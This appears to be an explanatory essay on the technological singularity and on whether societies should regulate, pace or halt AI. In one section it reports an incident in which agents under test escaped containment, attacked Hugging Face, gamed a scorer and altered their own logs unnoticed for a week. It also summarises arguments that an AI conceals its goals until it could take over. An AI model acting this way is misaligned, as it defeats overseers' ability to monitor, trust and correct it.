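# Whether the prospect of a technological singularity should lead societies to regulate or pause AI

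## What is a technological singularity, and how could societies restrain AI?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines would cause change too fast for people to foresee or control. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century, and for decades it was discussed mostly by science fiction writers, futurists and a few academics. It now concerns governments because companies are using AI to build AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them. At Anthropic, one of these companies, AI wrote only a few per cent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. If this process ran away, it could bring cures for diseases and great wealth, or it could end in human extinction. People disagree about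 whether to speed it up, regulate it, slow it down or stop it.

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that builds more capable AI, which then does that research better. American government documents may use "superintelligence" more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump issued an order rebranding AI, including ordinary AI, as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, as The News International reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

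### Good's argument and its successors

The British statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument in 1965. It runs in five steps.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".
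5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

Many later quotations stop there and omit Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reproduced the fuller text in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). But according to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he also wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

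Vinge gave the idea its usual name. He had used "singularity" in a 1983 article, and in 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recorded a related use by John von Neumann. In the 1993 essay, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would open a similar gap between itself and humans, and at that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded".

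The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his account of the singularity on growth curves rather than on a machine that designs its successor. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then contain about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology and to live as long as they wished. He called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and said that growth would stay finite, though steep enough to look like a break in history.

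Good's fourth step is the least secure, because a machine that could design a better one might not do so, and each improvement might be smaller than the last. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument in a way that shows where critics can dispute it. His premises are that there will be AI of at least human level, that this will lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+"), and that AI+ will lead to superintelligence ("AI++"). He suggested that AI++ would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

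Each premise of Chalmers's argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and "active prevention", such as people stopping the research because they decide a singularity would be bad. He therefore concluded that superintelligence will come unless a defeater prevents it, and public policy could be one.

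### Three meanings of the word

These writers described more than one kind of event. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people mix up separate theories, and pointed out that the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends current trends to predict the technology of 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable and that smarter machines will not make progress depart from those trends. For policy, it helps to distinguish an intelligence explosion, an economic explosion and a point past which prediction fails.

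Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances in AI itself into months or less. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems that enlarge it further. The definition does not require infinite growth. It is disputed whether this feedback loop would overcome shortages of computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

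Economists use "singularity" for growth in output. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. In Type II output becomes infinite by a particular date. A simple equation produces the second kind. Let *A* stand for the level of technology and suppose that it improves at the rate

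d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1+φ).

If φ is zero, technology grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If φ is negative, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If φ is positive, each advance raises the growth rate, and *A* passes every finite value before the date *t*\* = 1/(φ*A*₀^φ), where *A*₀ is the starting level. Chalmers gives an example from Yudkowsky in which machines that design their own processors double in speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, then after three, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would occur within that time.

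Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that only this "hyperbolic" pattern gives a true mathematical singularity, and that in finite natural systems friction usually flattens the curve well before the critical date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) revisits a well-known cautionary case in its introduction. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which did not happen. Growth theory also allows outcomes other than an explosion. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, include a fall in the growth rate and a permanent one-off rise in it, like the one that followed the Industrial Revolution.

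An intelligence explosion would not necessarily cause explosive economic growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if production depends on physical tasks that superintelligence cannot greatly improve, those tasks limit output however intelligent machines become. Computing is a small precedent, since machine calculation has become roughly a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War without economic growth accelerating. In some of the three economists' models, however, enough automation produces explosive growth without any prior leap in intelligence.

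The third meaning, the horizon, is about what people can know. Yudkowsky illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only if they played as well as it did. That is a fair point about moves, but a weaker player could still predict that Deep Blue would win. If the horizon meant that nothing could be predicted, it would undercut every side of the policy debate, because nobody could give a reason to expect disaster rather than abundance, or the reverse.

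The case for special restraint requires only a modest version of the first kind of singularity. The central worry is that AI will improve faster than people can test it, pass laws about it or build defences. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. A few months of very rapid progress could open a dangerous gap between threats and defences even if national income hardly moved. Economic growth matters instead for estimating how large the benefits of AI would be. The case for some other rules, such as those against AI-assisted fraud, doesn't depend on a singularity.

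### From disclosure rules to a permanent ban

Proposals to restrain AI differ mainly in what they forbid. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Response | What it forbids |
|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Hiding specified facts, such as how much AI research a company has automated |
| Testing before release | Releasing a system before evaluators have checked it for dangerous abilities |
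| Pacing | Raising AI capabilities faster than an agreed rate |
| Pause | Building more capable AI for a limited time |
| Moratorium | Building more capable AI until stated conditions hold, such as proof of safety |
| Permanent ban | Ever building the prohibited kind of AI |

The order is only approximate, because a moratorium with mild conditions could end sooner than a long pause, and one with impossible conditions would amount to a permanent ban. Coverage also matters, since a government could pause every large training run or only the use of AI to do AI research. Under most such proposals, people could keep using existing systems.

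Testing before release may come too late to catch self-improvement. Chan and colleagues observe that companies first use their research systems internally, so a feedback loop could be well under way before any product reaches the public. They therefore ask policymakers to consider independent evaluation before internal use, along with standard reports on how far companies have automated their research. Their list also includes limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse such rules by writing them to slow every company except a favourite.

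Someone who opposes a pause may still want AI to be regulated and slowed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but said this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The same essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the most advanced AI more generally. A survey or vote that offered only "pause" and "no pause" would therefore group Amodei with people who want no new rules.

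Amodei disagrees with supporters of a moratorium partly over facts rather than values. He believes that companies can build advanced AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also has a strategic objection, which is that he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. In 1993, Vinge went further and argued that prohibition could not work at all, because automation's economic and military advantages are so large that banning it only ensures that someone else gets there first. If he is right, his argument counts most heavily against bans that bind a single country. It counts less against disclosure rules, because they require companies to give up much less.

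### How to weigh the gains against the losses

Comparing these responses requires a way to combine large gains, large losses and uncertain odds. The usual starting point is expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $10. For AI, suppose success is a gain of 100 units and catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. With a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected value is 90 − 100, or −10. With a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of catastrophe, it is 95 − 50, or +45.

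The numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of safeguards can matter as much as the choice of whether to build. Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the choices of developers and governments change the odds. An expected value calculation can account for this if each policy gets its own probabilities, though estimating those probabilities is much harder than doing the multiplication.

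A hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a disaster or death happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to a chance of about 40% over fifty years. People debating whether to delay AI weigh two hazards against each other. One is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which careful work might reduce. The other is the ordinary chance of dying of illness or old age, which everyone still faces while waiting for any cures that AI might bring.

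People also disagree about whose gains and losses count. On the person-affecting view, the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. On the impersonal view, people who may never exist count too. For example, if a couple is deciding whether to have a child who would be happy, the child's happiness is a reason in favour on the impersonal view, whereas on the person-affecting view nobody loses if they decide against it.

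The person-affecting and impersonal views give very different estimates of how many lives a lower risk of extinction would save. Suppose eight billion people are alive, 800 billion more could live later, and a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The policy saves 80 million lives in expectation if only the living count, as on the person-affecting view, and about eight billion if future people count too, as on the impersonal view. The impersonal view therefore tends to justify longer delays for safety. The person-affecting view does not automatically favour haste, though, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

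A government cannot permit the benefits of a singularity and prohibit its dangers, because the same technology would produce both. Chalmers wrote that a singularity could cure all known diseases and end poverty, but could also end the human race. A machine able to do the research behind the cures would have much of the ability that makes it dangerous. Stopping its development would mean giving up the cures, while speeding it up would bring the danger closer. Any sensible judgment has to weigh the possible gains and losses together, since both may be the largest in human history.

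## How likely are a singularity and a resulting catastrophe?

Any estimate of the danger needs two separate probabilities. One is the chance that AI progress becomes self-sustaining, with each round of improvement bringing on the next. The other is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which could happen with or without such a loop. If *S* stands for a self-sustaining explosion and *C* for a catastrophe, then

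P(*C*) = P(*S*) × P(*C* if *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*C* if not *S*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explosion has a 10% chance of happening, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 2% + 1.8%, or 3.8%. Someone who halves their estimate of the chance of an explosion should lower the total to 2.9%, a drop of about a quarter.

### Reasons to doubt an explosion

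In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come near human intelligence, but doubts that they would then rapidly move far beyond it. The hypothesis requires growth in intelligence to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, so advocates usually assume faster, hyperbolic growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

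One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips improved steadily from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and companies needed ever more labour and money to maintain the rate of improvement. Thorstad attributes the decline to the problems getting harder rather than to the people working on them, so machine researchers would face it too.

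He also expects bottlenecks. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If nine-tenths of the work took no time, the whole would go only ten times faster. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's AI model, Claude, now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. Building new chip factories and power supplies would be even harder to speed up than code review.

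In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence grows equals "optimisation power", the design effort that goes into improving a system, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes the growth rate proportional to *I*². He based this assumption on the steady doubling of computing capacity, which he treated as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort on improving chips rose steeply, which suggests that recalcitrance increased. Thorstad is right about this, so Bostrom's assumption lacks its main historical support.

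Thorstad's argument from performance records is less convincing. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those rating scales are logarithmic, so each fixed gain in points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Linear gains in ratings are therefore not clear evidence of slow improvement.

Diminishing returns would also not stop a loop in which research effort grew fast enough to offset them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously hinder work that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.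 A few years of AI progress in a few months might require no more than that. His argument therefore counts heavily against godlike machines arriving within days, but much less against the modest explosion that concerns policymakers.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

In a simple model of self-improvement, each unit of progress in AI leads, through faster research, to a further *g* units. Total progress is then 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below one and grows without limit if *g* is one or more. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this model, that puts *g* between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI's help would raise total progress by 11 to 25%. Naam adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Lambert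 (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

OpenAI's figures suggest that AI is taking on research work quickly but unevenly. In September, the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put the work of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better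 at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

A doubled success rate does not mean that AI research is going twice as fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace of research in an eleven-week study at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the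 estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

For comparison, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The dates and measures differ, but bottlenecks in other steps would explain why code rose eightfold while progress roughly doubled.

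According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI researchers still criticised their agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

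These results suggest that AI is already speeding up research in at least one leading company, but they do not show a self-sustaining loop. If AI caused all of the acceleration at Anthropic, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times would correspond to a *g* of roughly 0.1 to 0.65 in the simple model. Naam's estimate is near the bottom of that range, and even the top is below one. The model treats *g* as fixed, but *g* could rise as AI takes over more of the research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

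### AI as normal technology

Even if AI research did accelerate, the effects could take decades to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed society, and reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the diffusion of those products as people and organisations adapt. A model can do well on tests long before anyone builds a useful product from it, and hospitals, courts and factories may take much longer to change how they work.

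The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but replies that this would not make AI "normal" in the sense of being like earlier technologies. The reply is logically sound, though it gives no positive reason to expect an explosion.

AI's slow spread through the economy is a good reason to doubt an early economic explosion, but a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion inside a few companies, because the companies building AI can adopt it much faster than everyone else. OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and by October $2,400 worth.

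### What experts think the risk is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median answer of 5%. Others, asked how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. Most participants also gave at least about even odds to the argument that, once machines did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

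These answers date from before AI agents took over much of the coding at leading companies. A later survey by Severin Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had only 111 respondents and was designed mainly to explain disagreement, so it can't show whether the 2023 median has moved. Of those respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They fell broadly into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned respondents tended to know least about such ideas, but that doesn't prove them wrong, because worried people may read more about AI safety.

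Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 99%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Part of the spread comes from wording. The 2023 respondents' median was twice as high for a catastrophe caused by loss of control of AI as for one caused by AI in general, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. Mentioning a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The choice of average also matters, because a minority of very high answers pulled the means to 16% and 19%, far above the medians.

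The time period explains another part of the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 experts and skilled forecasters who disagreed sharply. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Long discussion barely narrowed the gap. But for severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or very low well-being, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was about how soon serious harm would occur and how severe it would be.

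Small disagreements about the steps of an argument can also produce a large disagreement about its conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, from the feasibility of advanced AI agents to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. In 2021 he gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps held, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who gave every step 80% would reach 26%, compared with 0.4% for someone who gave every step 40%.

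There is no record of similar events to check these numbers against. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are therefore too unreliable to guide policy. That conclusion is too strong, because a government that ignores the estimates still acts on some implicit view of the risk. The surveys justify treating the danger as more than negligible, but they can't support a calculation whose result changes when 5% becomes 10%.

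### The Hugging Face incident and oversight

Events in 2026 provide more direct evidence about whether people can keep AI under control. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and around 700 joined the attack.

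OpenAI had given the agents problems from a cybersecurity test, some of them perhaps impossible to solve. The agents soon found a way to produce answers without doing the work. According to the investigators, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and they altered logs of their own actions. OpenAI did not find out for about a week, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

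The incident shows that AI systems can coordinate, conceal their actions and cause harm outside the laboratory without being superintelligent, but not that these agents wanted power over people or could have taken it. They were trying to score well on a test, and OpenAI was running them without the safeguards it uses for public products. Once the company understood what had happened, it restricted its systems and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and warned that there might not be another.

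Oversight may also become harder. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, that it could not assume safety work would keep pace with them, and that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Since the July attack, according to Forlini, the company has examined its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions much more closely. Such checks work only if the records are accurate, and the agents in the attack had tampered with theirs. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that, under current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

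In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Does the case for restraint need a singularity?

Carlsmith's six steps do not include an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes arguments that do not rely on one but says they face three problems. First, slower progress would give people and rival AI systems time to react, making it harder for a single machine to take control. Second, less powerful machines might be unable to destroy humanity, and Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do so. Third, if the threat is distant, later generations may be better able to deal with it.

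An AI system would still need far more destructive power to end civilisation than to break into a company's computers, and nobody has shown in detail how it would get that power. The argument for waiting is weaker than it was, because systems that could cause serious damage already exist. The argument that there would be time to react depends on people noticing that something is wrong, which took OpenAI a week.

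A catastrophe could also happen while people still control AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new biological weapons and the seizure of power by whoever controls the most advanced AI among the risks. They also argue that fast progress would itself be dangerous because human decision-making would not speed up to match. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. This argument depends on technology accelerating sharply, but not on a machine a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

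A sceptic about the singularity should accept some measures more readily than others. The case for rules on containing agents, reporting incidents and testing models before companies use them internally depends only on AI being able to do serious harm, which the Hugging Face attack demonstrated. A review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not count against laws on existing harms such as deepfakes either. Limits on using AI to build better AI are justified only if there is a real chance that the feedback loop will outpace safety work. METR's findings give reason to take that chance seriously but do not establish it.

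The case for a moratorium on superintelligence depends on stronger premises about what such machines could do and how likely they are to escape control. It does not require an intelligence explosion, because superintelligence could arrive through years of steady progress. The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's sceptical essay, wrote that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion. Slower progress would leave more time for testing and building defences, which makes gradual regulation more attractive than an immediate halt. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their warning applies more strongly to a halt that would be hard to reverse than to one that ends when developers can show their systems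 are safe.

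## Why do some people want superintelligence halted?

Supporters of a halt think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods, and that people could still build it later with better ones. Their argument has four premises.

1. Nobody can undo human extinction.
2. Nobody knows a method that would make a superintelligence reliably safe.
3. If the first superintelligence is unsafe, people may not get a second attempt.
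4. The benefits of superintelligence will still be available later.

Supporters of a halt conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until there is a reliable method for making it safe. Their argument also assumes, without saying so, that governments can enforce a halt and that the time gained would make superintelligence safer. Some supporters also appeal to precaution, but the argument can work with ordinary expected value.

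The fullest defence of the premises is *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *The Problem* argues that developers "grow" modern AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, so it selects for behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproducing and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food because such food once kept them alive. People still have that taste, and they now satisfy it with junk food. An AI trained to win approval might likewise end up wanting something that coincided with approval only during training.

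MIRI argues that if the first attempt at superintelligence fails, people will not get a second. An AI too weak to overpower people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its goals are really tested only once it could take over. If it fails then, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. MIRI calls this test the "first critical try". Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively.

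The claim that no reliable method exists is well supported. MIRI quotes OpenAI's admission in July 2023 that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, and in September 2026 OpenAI still did not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. But an unreliable method might still work, so MIRI's 90% estimate also depends on it being right that the system would probably have harmful goals, that it would win any conflict, and that lessons from weaker systems would not carry over.

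The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence on that last point. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after a failure that killed nobody, which is how engineers normally make a technology safer. But the company took a week to notice the attack, and a more capable system might have done something irreversible in that time.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky calls the choice between getting those benefits "now or never" a false dichotomy. He points out that medical research can continue without superintelligence and that narrower AI tools can speed it up. He also recommends preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them, though nobody has ever been revived this way. Humanity as a whole can wait for the benefits, but someone who dies during a fifty-year halt never receives the cures. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligence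 would kill the same people anyway. That answer is good if catastrophe is nearly certain but poor if the risk is 5%, because a person with a fatal illness already faces much worse odds.

### From six months to an open-ended ban

Since 2023, campaigners have called for longer pauses with conditions that are harder to meet. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. They also wanted developers to build more powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a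 Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a pause on all AI research or on products already on the market.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies carried on developing AI. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". He had not expected the letter to stop them.

Yudkowsky wanted a pause much longer than six months. In an essay for TIME that March, he compared a conflict with a hostile superhuman AI to the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think it is hard to predict how a superintelligence would defeat humanity but easy to predict that it would. Their claim assumes that the builders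 use something like current techniques, a condition the book's title omits. A sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong agreed with the claim after adding "probably" before "dies".

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty against developing superintelligence, and their website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The treaty would have no end date, but they do not want it to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they propose delaying superintelligence, perhaps for several decades, while biotechnology produces much more intelligent humans, who might then get it right on the first try.

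In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which many more people could accept because it does not predict extinction. The text, which appears in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

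| Demand | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Time, then confidence that effects are positive and risks manageable |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Development of superintelligence and work leading towards it | No fixed end, perhaps several decades | Researchers able to build it safely on the first try |
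| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed end | Scientific consensus on safety and public support |

Russell's description makes the Statement sound milder than it is. Aircraft makers also have to show that their products are safe before selling them, but they can do so with test flights. If MIRI is right about testing, nobody could fully demonstrate that a superintelligence is safe before building one. The Statement also does not define "broad consensus". Experts' estimates of the danger still differ widely, so agreement may be a long way off. The Statement requires public support as well, so voters could keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied.

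### How much delay is safety worth?

Anyone proposing a ban that might last for decades needs to say how much delay a given gain in safety is worth. Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gave an answer for people who hold the impersonal view. He first estimated how many potential lives would be lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

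Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny share of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

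A simple calculation shows where a number of that size comes from. Suppose that humanity has a future of *T* years if it survives, that every year is equally valuable, and that the chance of survival is *p* if companies build superintelligence now. A halt uses up *D* of those years and raises the chance of survival by Δ. The halt breaks even when

(*p* + Δ)(*T* − *D*) = *pT*, so Δ = *pD*/(*T* − *D*).

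Suppose the future lasts a billion years and a halt delays superintelligence by 10 million years, or 1% of that time. If the chance of survival without a halt is 99%, the halt must raise it to 100% to break even, and if the chance is 80%, to about 80.8%. The gain needed is never more than one percentage point. A fifty-year halt would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by one part in twenty million.

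The calculation even overstates the loss from waiting, because it gives no value to the years of delay, although people would still be alive during them. On Bostrom's assumptions, the length of a halt hardly matters compared with its effect on the risk. But the argument supports whichever policy gives humanity the best chance of survival, which may not be a halt. If a badly run ban made catastrophe slightly more likely, the same calculation would be an equally strong reason to oppose it.

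### What if later dangers are just as great?

Bostrom's result depends on survivors having a very long future. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion the previous section described, shows what happens if they do not. In his simplest model every century of human existence has the same value *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction *r* in each one. The expected value of the future is then

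*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

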